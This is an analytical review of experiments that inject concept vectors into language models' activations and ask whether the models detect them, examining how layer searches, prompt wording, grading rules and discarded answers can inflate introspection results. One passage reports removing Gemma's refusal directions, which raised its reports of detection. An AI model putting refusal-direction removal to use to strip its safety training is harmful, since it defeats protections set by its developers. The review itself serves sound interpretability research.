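The grid in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* changed between versions of the paper, and the conclusions changed with it. In the first version, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 8B detected and named the injected concept 20% of the time. This matched Lindsey's figure for Claude, and they concluded that introspection is not exclusive to large models.

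The 20% came from the best setting, layer 15 with a strength of 9. The rate over all settings was 3.3%. The experiment used ten concepts, and each combination of layer, strength and vector type produced at most 20 answers, so the best one had at most four successes. The match with Claude is between the best results of two different searches.

Another result impressed them more. When they told the model that they had injected a thought and asked how strong it was, the model chose the right category out of four up to 70% of the time, which they compared with 25% for guessing. But the 70% also came from a single setting, a strength of 9, where the right answer was always "moderate". A model that answered "moderate" whatever the strength would have scored 100% at that setting. Over all settings the model was right 18.3% of the time, which is less than 25%, although garbled answers counted as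 wrong.

The revised version, *Detecting the Disturbance*, used eight layers and five strengths and attributed the yes answers to a general drift towards yes. It also reported two tests whose results such a drift cannot explain. In the localisation test, the experimenters inject a vector into one of ten numbered sentences and ask the model which one. They repeat this for every position, so a habit of answering "3" scores no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B identified the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In the strength comparison, the experimenters inject two sentences at different strengths, ask the model which injection is stronger, and then repeat the test with the strengths swapped. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% for guessing.

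These results are better evidence than a model simply answering yes, because the answer depends on where the injection was. But the ability may be modest. Rubin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the injection's location from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even when Olmo 3 was untrained and its weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The architecture alone spreads traces of the injection to later tokens, and a model that has learned to use those traces can succeed at localisation without being able to report much else about itself.

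For the strength comparison, Hahami and colleagues' fine-tuning paper of July 2026 gives averages over the whole grid. Before fine-tuning, all three Llama models average below 50%, with the largest model at 44.1% and the smallest at 30.2%. Always choosing the first sentence would give exactly 50%, so the models must have chosen the weaker injection more often than the stronger one. If an injection draws the model towards a sentence at some settings and away from it at others, the result at the best setting will look like an accurate sense of strength.

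The same paper repeats the check on control questions, but it uses the same model, layers and strengths as the earlier paper, so this is not independent confirmation. Over the 40 settings, the two shifts again correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006 logits. An appendix gives the same two numbers for a different grid, with three layers and strengths up to 250, and draws the opposite conclusion, that the yes answers reflect genuine sensitivity. It treats −0.006 as the shift on the control question rather than the difference between the two shifts. In the earlier paper, the control answers moved by more than 3 logits at one setting, so the appendix is probably wrong.

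### How a search can find a gap that means nothing

A control question at the same setting can also mislead, as the blog post *Introspection or confusion?* shows with the open model Mistral 22B. The experiment asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, separately, whether it believed that 1+1=3. The steering vector was the difference between a greeting in ordinary type and the same greeting in capitals.

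Without an injection, the model answered no both when asked about an injected thought and when asked whether 1+1=3. As the injection strength increased, the yes logit rose relative to the no logit on both questions. The two curves had the same shape, but the answers switched to yes at different strengths. At a strength of about 6, the model answered yes to the question about the injected thought and still answered no to 1+1=3.

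An experimenter who tested only that strength would seem to have a detection and a clean control. Suppose that, before the injection, the yes logit is 4 below the no logit for the question about injected thoughts, and 7 below it for the control question. These numbers are invented, but they show how the gap arises:

| Upward shift on both questions | Injected thought | Control question |
|---|---|---|
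| 3 | −1, so no | −4, so no |
| 5 | +1, so yes | −2, so no |
| 8 | +4, so yes | +1, so yes |

The middle row looks like self-knowledge, although the injection affected both questions equally. The gap appears because the model was more confident that 1+1 is not 3, which made its answer to the control question harder to change than its answer to the real one. A search for the setting with many detections and few false answers to the control question will pick that row. The search then selects on a confound, because the control question is part of the selection criterion.

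The author found the same pattern across a grid of layers and strengths, and in smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. Random vectors had a similar effect. The author acknowledges that these results don't bear on larger models. At high strengths, Claude's answers to Lindsey's control questions were no longer yes or no, so the pattern in the bottom row of the table never appeared. This is some evidence against the same explanation for Claude, but Lindsey did not publish the logits that would settle the question.

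A commenter on the post used Lindsey's prompt and his kind of vector on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and got more mixed results. The two curves rose nearly together for "water" but separated clearly for "sandwich". With "logic" injected into the larger model at a strength of 2, the answer about the injected thought moved to yes while the control fell below its starting point, which an equal drift on both questions cannot produce. Random vectors of the same length had weaker effects than concept vectors. Choosing which concepts to show is another forking path. The commenter saw more cases of separation in the larger model but gave no counts, so it is hard to know how typical "logic" is.

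*Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 models at seven depths and five injection strengths, and subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the question about detection. The difference averaged 0.013 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but it varied widely between models. It was +4.14 for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and −2.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The two shifts were therefore about equal on average, but not in some individual models. The post used the same strengths, from 3.5 to 6, for every model, although the same strength can disturb one model slightly and another severely.

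### The argument over Qwen's layers

vgel injected into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen's 64. The author of *Introspection or confusion?* objected that vgel seemed to be cherry-picking the layers, and predicted that a full sweep would show similar patterns for the control questions. vgel replied that the middle third was the first choice, made on theoretical grounds and never adjusted.

In the blog post's appendix, vgel is less confident and calls the range "a bit haphazard". vgel also describes a search of all 2,016 possible ranges of consecutive layers for the one that made "yes" most likely when "cat" was injected. vgel settled on layers 18 to 33, which came close to the maximum. The probability of a "yes" rose from 53% to 89% for "cat". For "bread", which was not used in the search, it rose from 20% to 73%.

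These numbers mostly support vgel. The original range was probably not cherry-picked for strong detection, since the search improved on it. Detection also improved for "bread", so the gain is not just a quirk of one vector.

But the search rewarded any yes, whatever the cause, so it could have favoured a general drift towards yes. Answers to the control questions did not change at the new setting, but these questions were hard to sway because vgel had dropped every one to which the unaltered model gave yes a probability above 1%. On the rest, with the original layers, injecting "cat" raised the average probability of yes from 0.001% to 0.005%. This is a shift of roughly 1.6 logits, compared with 5.0 for the question about the injected thought, though rounding makes the 1.6 imprecise. The comparison suggests that some drift was present but accounted for only part of the effect.

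In reply to the objection, vgel also ran a sweep on one of the control questions, whether the model has a special interest in fruits. The shift towards yes was slight and peaked in different layers from those that worked best for detection, whereas in Mistral the two patterns had coincided. The critic then accepted that something like introspection was going on in Qwen, but still thought it hard to separate from noise. The critic next tried a localisation test, which worked surprisingly well.

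vgel offers no firm explanation for one result of the search. With the original layers, injecting "cat" made the model talk about cats when asked what it was thinking about. With layers 18 to 33, the model no longer talked about cats, although it detected the injection more often. The new range may separate detection from the ordinary effect of steering, or the vector may no longer represent cats at those layers and the model may be reacting only to the disturbance.

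### Comparing each model at its own best setting

Researchers who compare models usually give each one its own best layer and strength. This makes sense because models differ in depth and in the size of their activations, so a fixed setting, such as layer 20 at strength 4, would be a different test in each model and would favour whichever one it happened to suit. Lindsey chose settings this way for Claude models, then subtracted each model's false positive rate from its success rate.

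Taking the maximum result across layers favors models in which more layers are tested. The fine-tuning paper tests every third layer, or 6 layers in the smallest Llama model and 11 in the largest, so the largest has nearly twice as many chances of a lucky or confounded result. Subtracting the results of sham runs, as Lindsey does, doesn't correct for this, because sham runs have no layer to search over.

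The ranking of models can also depend on how the researcher summarises the grid. These are the fine-tuning paper's localisation results for the three Llama models before any fine-tuning:

| Model | Average over the grid, ten sentences | Best setting, ten sentences | Best setting, five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 15.4% | 20% or less |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 100% | about 65% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 100% | about 88% |
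| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 20% |

At their best settings with ten sentences, the two larger models both score 100%. With five sentences, which should be easier, the 3B model drops to about 65%. The five-sentence figures average over 1,000 vectors, while the ten-sentence figures come from a much smaller evaluation, so the best scores don't measure the same thing. Averaged over the grid, the two larger models differ by only 2.4 percentage points. A best score also can't improve once it reaches 100%. Fine-tuning raised the 3B model's average from 14.4% to 34.7% but left its best score unchanged.

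An average is also flawed because it falls whenever the researcher adds useless settings to the grid, such as very late layers or strengths that wreck the output. The five-sentence comparison included a strength of 250, which would be about 100 times the typical activation at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Some researchers choose the layer and injection strength on one set of trials and score the model on another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tries eight strengths at each layer in a range chosen for each model, with 1,000 trials per combination, and selects a combination without using the test results. It also fixes the tie-breaking rule in advance. This procedure prevents a combination that did well by chance from inflating the final score, but it doesn't remove the effect of a confound, so the control conditions still need their own search over layers and strengths.

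A layer and strength that suit one version of a model may not suit another. Rubin and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through its training at layer 0 and a relative strength of 4, the setting at which the finished model answered best. They had picked this setting after a wider sweep, in which they chose the best setting for the classifier and for the model's answers separately. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the model's answers were no better than guessing, although the classifier could already find the injected sentence 98.3% of the time. The early model may have been unable to report what its activations contained, or it might have answered better at a different setting.

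## The wording of the prompt

Even with the layer and strength held fixed, changing the prompt's wording can move a model's rate of yes answers from 0.3% to 39.9%. The old prompt may have kept the model from showing an ability, or the new one may have produced the right answers in some other way. Which is more likely depends on what the rewording did.

### What rewording can change

A prompt can make a model more likely to say yes regardless of its internal state. *Latent Introspection* reports a clear case in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model from vgel's blog experiment. When a poetic text about attention came before the question about injected thoughts, the model gave "yes" a probability of 47% with no injection, and injecting a concept lowered that probability.

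Rewording can also produce a different question. In another version, the same researchers asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" They concede that a model can correctly say yes because the injection inclines it to talk about bread, without detecting the interference.

The wording can also supply the answer. One test in *Introspection or entropy?* asked models whether they detected an injected thought about oceans, so they could answer yes without having to identify the concept. Smaller hints are easy to miss. The main prompt in *Latent Introspection* states, "A concept has been injected into this message", even in runs without an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the words "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma3-27B to claim an injected thought about apples. The experimenters used only trial numbers from 1 to 10, and their false positive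 rate of zero applies to that range.

Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate willingness from the ability to tell injections from sham runs:

d′ = z(yes rate with an injection) − z(yes rate in sham runs)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(2.3%) is −2. A model that says yes in 1% of sham runs and 10% of runs with an injection has a d′ of about 1.0. A model with rates of 20% and 58% has about the same d′ but says yes more readily. A prompt that changes only this readiness moves both rates and leaves d′ unchanged. But d′ can't separate self-knowledge from a side effect of the injection, such as a general drift towards yes.

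### Asking Claude about anything unusual

Lindsey also asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injected thoughts. He used the best layer from the main experiment and a strength of 2. In 50 trials, the model answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. The 22-point difference is close to the main experiment's 20% success rate, so anyone counting only yes answers could have taken the result for a replication with a more neutral prompt.

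But only 2 of the 50 responses suggested any knowledge of the injected concept. The model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing" when the concept was "amphitheaters" and mentioned "different textures of remembering" when it was "memories".

Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the original prompt heightens the model's ability to detect injections. Another possibility is that the model noticed "bread" but had no particular reason to say so, because this prompt, unlike the original, doesn't ask what the thought is about. Opus 4.1 never claimed an injected thought in the sham runs of the main experiment, but with this prompt it reported something unusual in 20% of runs without an injection. A false positive rate of zero for one question therefore can't be assumed to hold for others.

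Injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. To test whether the model was using detection as a pretext, Lindsey tried another variant of the prompt, which told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention the injected concept after either answer. The detection rate was 18% (nine of 50 trials), about the same as before. The 95% interval is 10% to 31%, so the pretext might explain some of the original detections but probably not most of them.

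### A document about introspection

The jump from 0.3% to 39.9% comes from *Latent Introspection*. As in vgel's experiment, the researchers injected concepts only during the first turn. They measured the probability of "yes" for nine concepts, with and without a document arguing that models can introspect. The document explained how information about earlier activations can reach later text and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

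| First turn | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), injection | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.2% | 0.3% | about 0.1 |
| Document about introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | about 2.2 |

The false positive rate rose fourfold, but by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had merely made the model more willing to say yes, d′ would have stayed near 0.1 and the model would have said yes to about 1% of injections. So the document strengthened the link between the injection and the answer. The d′ values are rough because the researchers averaged probabilities over concepts and vectors instead of counting answers.

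It is harder to say which feature of the document had this effect. The researchers crossed four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of document, making 24 prompts. They scored each prompt by averaging the yes rate on trials with an injection and the no rate on trials without one, so guessing gives 50%. With the accurate description, Qwen scored 70% with the introspection document and no more than 57% with any other, including an upbeat text about gardening and a history of introspection in human psychology. This makes the document's content a more likely explanation than its length or cheerful tone.

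Other parts of the grid fit this explanation badly. With the same document, a prompt that falsely said the researcher had fine-tuned the model's weights scored 84%, so whatever the model detected, it could not tell what kind of interference it was. The question about a salient concept scored 68% without any document and did best, at 84%, after a page of meaningless Latin filler.

The researchers then ran the same prompts on two larger models:

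| Accurate description | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 50.1% | 55% | 75.2% |
| Document about introspection | 69.6% | 88.6% | 37.9% |

The document raised Llama's false positive rate to 97%. A researcher who tested only the prompt without the document would have found the ability in Llama and missed it in the smaller Qwen model. Testing only the prompt with the document would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

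Qwen also has an internal signal that does not show in its answers. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, to see which word was most probable at each stage. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, and the last two or three layers lowered it again. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

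### The mutual-information check

A general shift towards answering yes could produce a high yes rate, but it could not help the model name the right concept. The researchers therefore used the numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection". They shuffled the list between trials so that a preference for a particular number would not help either.

They summarised the answers as mutual information, which measures how far the model's answer narrows down the injected concept:

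I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. I is 0 if the answers have nothing to do with the injection, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model is always right. With the accurate description, I rose from 0.61 bits without a document to 1.05 bits with the introspection document. The highest I for any prompt was 1.66 bits.

Consistent mistakes also raise mutual information. Suppose a model answers "programming" for five of the nine concepts, including programming itself, and "truth" for the other four, including truth. It is right about two concepts out of nine, but the mutual information between the concepts and its answers is 0.99 bits.

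Qwen's answers with the introspection document look much like this. It chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43.0% of the time on average over all nine concepts. For "truth", the figures were 95.6% and 32.1%. These two words made up three quarters of its answers. Averaged over the nine concepts, it was right 29.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The result for "love" was better than the raw score suggests, because the model chose it 38.9% of the time when it was injected and 4.8% on average. It chose "death" less often when that was the injected concept than it did overall.

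The check rules out both noise and a pure drift towards yes. Random vectors of the same length also left the yes rate almost unchanged. But the researchers took these readings at layer 62, before the signal fades, and dropped the "no injection" option before the calculation, so the result describes information in the late layers, not what the model would have answered.

High mutual information does not show that the model recognised any interference. The highest value, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt under which the model's yes and no answers were no better than chance. Across the 24 prompts, mutual information correlated with the yes rate under injection at 0.68, but a prompt can raise that rate by making the model more willing to say yes. In the two larger models, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

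### The strongest case for robustness

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, provides the best evidence that detection survives rewording. Lindsey's original prompt and his variant with a free choice of concept both gave moderate detection rates and no false positives. A sceptical prompt, which put the injection rate at 20% and told the model to be conservative, also did. Detection persisted even under a prompt that rewarded it but penalised any mention of a concept. That is hard to explain if the model claims detections as a pretext for talking about the concept.

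The paper's abstract reports 0% false positives across diverse prompts, but two of the seven prompts don't fit that claim. One gave no explanation and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, much as Lindsey had. The other described injections loosely, as something "on the tip of your tongue". Both produced more false positives and fewer detections in both models. A prompt that required a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. The experimenters had picked Gemma's layer and strength because they worked best overall, apparently with the original prompt, so searching for the best settings separately for each prompt might have improved the results for some of the others. The robustness claim holds for prompts that state plainly what an injection is, and those prompts are similar to one another.

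The same prompt can also get opposite results from two versions of one model. Base models claim to detect injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. This changed during the training of OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage. After the stage that trained it to imitate good answers, its detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer one answer over another, its detection rate was 9.8 points above, and it gave almost no false positives.

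#### Removing refusals

The experimenters suspected that training models to refuse unsafe requests also teaches them to deny having internal states. They tested this by removing Gemma's refusal directions, the directions in its activations that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, detection with the right concept from 4.6% to 24.1%, and false positives from 0.0% to 7.3%. Removing random directions had no such effect.

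A change in willingness to report would by itself produce roughly these numbers. The rates after the removal give a d′ of 1.8. If d′ had been 1.8 before the removal too, a detection rate of 10.8% would have come with a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the measured 0.0%. On this reading, the information was already in the model, and training had made the model less willing to report it. The calculation assumes that every concept is equally detectable, but at its standard setting Gemma detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63.

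#### Training a vector

The experimenters also trained a single vector to improve detection and added it to every run, with or without an injected concept. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate of detecting an injection and identifying the right concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Since the trained vector is the same in every run, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected, so the model must already have had that information.

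This is good evidence for a hidden signal but weaker evidence for self-knowledge, because the training targets were the same sentences that the test counts as correct. The vector also gave the model a general bias towards "yes" and made it worse at other tasks that involve reporting on itself. The rate at which Gemma reported that a planted hint had changed its answer fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. The rate at which it recognised text that someone else had put into its replies fell from 36.3% to 16.1%.

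#### Inside the model

The paper's account of the mechanism is relevant to whether the yes answers are merely drift. Just after the injection layer, very many features (patterns of activity in the MLPs) respond weakly to the injection. Together they suppress a smaller set of later features that promote the answer "no". Resetting those later features to their uninjected values reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their injected values into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time.

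These results could still mean that a disturbance shuts off a general habit of saying no, and many of these features do respond to negative answers of any kind. Another experiment provides evidence against the simplest version of that objection, in which some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". The experimenters took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. A vector that points towards "yes" in one direction should point away from it in the other, but the model reported the injection in both directions for 23.3% of pairs.

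### Naming the wrong concept and reversing the question

Naming the concept in the question supplies the answer, but it also makes it possible to test whether a model can tell which concept was injected. *Introspection or entropy?* asked about "oceans", for example, and injected either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". A model that could tell them apart should have said yes more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question. None of the 14 open models showed a significant difference.

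The post presents this as evidence against introspection. It is evidence that the model does not read the concept, at least when answering a yes-or-no question, but a model that noticed a disturbance without identifying it would give the same result.

The post also reversed the question and asked, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A drift towards "yes" would now make the model deny the injection, while real detection should push it towards "no". Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model moved towards "no", but it also did so on obvious truths, such as that the Earth is round. The 14-billion-parameter version moved towards "yes". The author explains the results by saying that an injection weakens whatever answer the model was confident in, so a firm "no" drifts towards "yes" and vice versa. This accounts for much of the pattern across questions, though the author has no good explanation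 for several individual models.

### Questions about another model

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, argued that large open models detect injections both by inference and by direct access to their own internal states. In the case of inference, a model injected with "blood" expects text about blood, so the actual conversation looks improbable and the model concludes that something is wrong. They have since revised and retitled the paper and lost confidence in the evidence for direct access, because of how the model responded to a differently worded prompt.

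The experiments covered 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 plus 771 other common nouns, on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported 30–60% of injections at the layers and strengths where it did well. It did much worse at late layers.

The choice of injection strengths depended partly on the outcome. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald used strengths of 7 to 10 in the main analysis because at those strengths at least 5% of responses were coherent at every layer and detection reached at least 25% at the best layer. They put strengths of 3 to 6 in an appendix because detection stayed below 25%. This rule guaranteed a peak detection rate of at least 25% in the main results, so reaching that level is not a finding. It also biases comparisons with other prompts, because the strengths were chosen to give a high yes rate only on the question about the model's own injected thoughts.

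They tested their control questions more strictly, injecting the ten concepts that each model detected most often at 15 layers and five strengths while asking 20 unrelated questions, for 15,000 trials per model. Among the questions that Qwen normally answered no, only "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" had a yes rate above 3%, at 22.7%. For Llama, the only exception was a question about whether snakes have eyelids, at 11.2%. Qwen wrongly answered yes to two questions without an injection, and its yes rate on those fell to about 50% with injections. This drop fits the idea that injections weaken confident answers, but the many questions that the models kept answering no do not fit it.

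Controls that kept the set-up of the original prompt were harder to pass. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials they would let it see images, feel its hands, touch things or see the user's face, and asked whether it was doing so. Injections made the model somewhat more likely to say yes, but less so than when the question was about injected thoughts. These controls also include the question about Donald Trump and the cow, which had a yes rate of up to 12–16%. Lederman and Mahowald read the gap between these rates and the 30–60% for injected thoughts as a sign of real access to internal states. But the gap could also arise as it did with 1+1=3, if the model is more certain that it has no hands than that nobody has injected a thought.

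In the most troubling control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that other model had received an injected thought, while injecting a concept into the model reading the transcript. The model reading the transcript had no evidence about the other model, so it should rarely have said yes. At many layers, however, it said yes about the other model almost as often as it did about itself, and at some injection strengths it did so more often.

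In the earlier layers, models answered yes much more often about themselves than about the other model. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence of direct access, because a general push towards yes should have affected the answers to both questions.

But the two prompts also differed in length. The question about the other model came with a long explanation and a quoted conversation. So Lederman and Mahowald wrote long prompts that presented the conversation as one between the researcher and "yourself". With these prompts, Qwen's yes rate in the early layers fell to about the same level as for the other model. They concluded that length had caused the gap. The long prompts also turn the live question into one about a quoted transcript, so length may not fully explain the gap. Either way, the gap is no longer good evidence that the model treats its own states differently.

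Lederman and Mahowald also tried the reverse, a short prompt about another model. They addressed "Qwen" and "Chat" as two participants and asked Qwen whether it detected a thought in Chat. The yes rate was far higher than with the long prompt about another model, though often still significantly below the rate when Qwen was asked about itself. The remaining difference supports direct access, but they give it little weight because the result is so sensitive to wording and the prompt uses a speaker role that the model has never encountered.

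### Detection without identification

The claim that remained after the revision is that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model can notice an injection without knowing what the concept is. Lederman and Mahowald have three pieces of evidence for this, and none depends on comparing the model with another.

The wrong answers vary little. In Qwen, "apple" made up more than 85% of the wrong guesses at early layers and moderate strengths. If the model were misreading the vector, its wrong guesses should change from one vector to another.

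Stopping the injection before the model began its answer left the detection rate about the same. Mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layer 50 and above but did not change significantly at layers 20 to 40. So in the later layers, the model often names the concept because the vector is still pushing it towards that word.

Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, regardless of the injection layer, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. In many responses, the first token already showed whether the model reported detecting an injection. It looks as if the model answers yes and then gives a default word unless the injection is strong enough to override it.

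*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Gemma detected injections best in the middle layers, while its ability to name the concept when forced to guess kept improving towards the final layers. Mostly separate parts of the model were responsible for the two abilities, with some overlap for injections in the later layers.

None of this settles whether noticing a disturbance amounts to self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models that report injections can't reliably tell them from matched changes to the text. It is also not fully clear why "apple" is such a common wrong guess. Qwen says "apple" 96.9% of the time when asked to name a word, so for Qwen it may simply be the word that comes up first. But "apple" is also Llama's most common wrong guess, even though Llama says it only 0.01% of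 the time when asked to name a word.

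## The rule for counting a success

Two experimenters can inject the same vectors, ask the same question and collect the same 100 answers, yet report success rates of 40% and 8% because they use different rules for what counts as a success.

### One answer under five rules

Suppose the injected concept is "bread" and 12 of the model's 100 answers resemble this one: "There's a smell of baking in my mind. That's odd. Yes, I think there is an injected thought." Another 8 begin with "yes" and then name bread, 20 begin with "yes" but name apples, and 60 say no.

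| Rule for a success | The baking answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes somewhere | Passes | 40% |
| Begins with yes | Fails | 28% |
| Says yes and names the concept or something close to it | Passes | 20% |
| Says yes and contains the word "bread" | Fails | 8% |
| Says yes first, then names the concept or something close to it | Fails | 8% |

Researchers have used versions of all five rules. The drawback of the last rule, which is closest to Lindsey's four conditions, is that it also rejects a model that noticed the injection immediately but mentioned baking before saying so.

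Changing the rule affects published results about as much as the invented ones. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment on Qwen3-235B, detection peaked at 53.9% with an injection at layer 30, while correct naming peaked at 13.9% with an injection at layer 70. Switching the rule from detection to correct naming would therefore cut the reported peak success rate to about a quarter and change the best layer.

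The success rate also depends on the denominator. At layer 30 of Llama 3.1 405B, the model detected 31.7% of injections and named the right concept in 12.9%, which is 41% of the injections it detected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports naming as a share of detections, with rates from 46.9% for concepts that Gemma seldom detected to 66.1% for those it detected at least 90% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which is a share of all trials.

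### Grading by another model

Most of these experiments produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model grades them. Lindsey's written instructions settle many borderline cases in advance. The grader should accept a tentative answer ("I think I detect an injected thought about...") but reject "Yes, I detect a bread", because it sounds as if the model is detecting a physical object. The grader should also accept a closely related word in place of the exact one, but it still has to judge how close the word must be.

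Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, to judge whether an answer named the right concept. They told it to be "extremely lenient" and found that it was sometimes too lenient. In the experiment where they stopped the injection before the answer began, they instead checked whether the answer contained the concept word.

String matching has its own errors. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study that trained models to report injections, used 13 patterns that signal a detection and 14 that signal a denial. In a hand check of 200 answers, 3 of the 100 counted as detections were misclassified because of phrases such as "I detect nothing". One of the 100 counted as denials was also misclassified.

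Such errors hardly matter for a model that detects nearly everything. But if a grader counts 1% of denials as detections, a model with a true detection rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of about 3%. Sham runs go through the same grader, so they should expose the problem if their denials are worded much like those in the real runs.

*Steering Awareness* also used a model as a judge and told it whether an injection had taken place. Medical researchers try to keep the people who assess patients from knowing who got the drug, because that knowledge can influence borderline judgments. A grader needs the injected word to decide whether the model named it, but not to decide whether the model said yes. Lindsey has a separate prompt for grading the yes that leaves the word out, though his success rate comes from a prompt that includes it. Grading the yes blind before grading the name would add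 one call per answer.

### Throwing out garbled answers

Lindsey counts a garbled answer as a failure. Lederman and Mahowald remove garbled, off-topic and hallucinated answers before calculating any detection rate because they consider such answers uninformative about introspection. But the injection causes the garbling, so removing these answers selects trials by an effect of the treatment, and the remaining trials may no longer resemble the sham runs.

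Suppose a model says yes in 10 of 100 sham runs, and that an injection garbles 60 of the denials and does nothing else:

| | Sham runs | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | 10 |
| No | 90 | 30 |
| Garbled | 0 | 60 |
| Yes, as a share of coherent answers | 10% | 25% |
| Yes, as a share of all answers | 10% | 10% |

The detection rate has risen from 10% to 25%, even though the injection has not turned any denial into a yes. If the injection had garbled mostly yes answers, the rate would have fallen.

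This can't create detections by itself. If a model never answers yes without an injection, and the injection only garbles its answers, there are no yes answers to raise the rate. Lederman and Mahowald's models gave no false positives, so their main finding holds. Their exact rates are less certain, and so are comparisons between layers, because coherence dipped sharply at layers 65 to 75 in Qwen and 50 to 60 in Llama. They ran one trial per concept at each setting and required at least 5% of answers to be coherent, so a rate could be based on as few as 41 of 821 answers.

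Ferrara (2026) encountered this problem in real data in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. The study altered the activations of eight open models of at most 15 billion parameters, for example by blanking out or rescaling them, and asked each model to say, in a fixed format, whether its computation had changed. In one set of experiments on three of the models, 11.1% of answers were unusable in sham runs and 14.4% under an intervention.

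d′ measures how well a model's answers separate interventions from sham runs. It was 0.022 when the unusable answers were dropped and −0.061 when they were kept and counted as no detection. In a larger set of 11,216 pairs of trials, the same switch changed d′ from 0.004 to −0.122. All four values are small, and Ferrara reads none of them as evidence for or against detection. But a researcher hoping for a positive or a negative result could have reported either from the same recordings, with an interval that excluded zero.

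Keeping the unusable answers is not always the safer choice. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave unusable answers more than 80% of the time. Its few usable answers were all the same, so its d′ was 0 when only those were counted. Counting the unusable answers as no detection raised d′ to 0.83, which looks like a substantial ability but reflects only how often the model gave usable answers in each condition. It is sensible to report both calculations, along with the share of unusable answers in each condition.

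### Answers, probabilities and logits

An experimenter who counts answers may miss the effect of an injection, because a model that strongly favors "no" can shift a long way toward "yes" and still answer "no". If the "yes" logit rises from 12 below the "no" logit to 6 below, the odds of a "yes" grow about 400-fold, but the probability is still only 0.25%.

The blog post on 14 open models raises this as an objection to Lindsey's control questions, which he scored by counting yes answers. Its own score is the logit shift on the question about injected thoughts minus the shift on factual questions. Llama 3B (+3.27) and OLMo 7B (−2.79) were also far from the near-zero average, along with the two Qwen models at +4.14 and −2.83.

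The post reports a 95% interval of about ±0.15 logits around the average, which is much too narrow for a claim about models in general. The post presumably counts each concept in each model as a separate observation. If each of the 14 models counts as one observation instead, those four scores alone imply an interval of at least ±1 logit. So the result does not establish that a typical open model scores near zero.

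Nor is it clear that logits are the right unit. These are the post's averages for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with the probabilities worked out as if each average came from a single question:

| | Yes minus no, before | Shift | Yes minus no, after | P(yes), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought | −2.4 | +0.7 | −1.7 | 8% and 16% |
| Factual questions | −8.9 | +3.6 | −5.3 | 0.01% and 0.5% |

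The factual questions moved five times as far as the question about injected thoughts when measured in logits, which is why this model's score is so low, but the question about injected thoughts moved much further when measured in percentage points. None of the answers changed, because "no" stayed more likely than "yes" throughout.

A fourth way to read the result is to compare proportional changes. The answer to the first question moved 30% of the way to zero, and the answer to the second moved 40%. If injections weaken firm answers, as the post argues, an answer that starts further from zero will move further in logits. A model can then get a strongly negative score just because it gives a firmer "no" to whether the Earth is flat than to whether anyone has tampered with it. In that case, the −2.83 is weak evidence against introspection.

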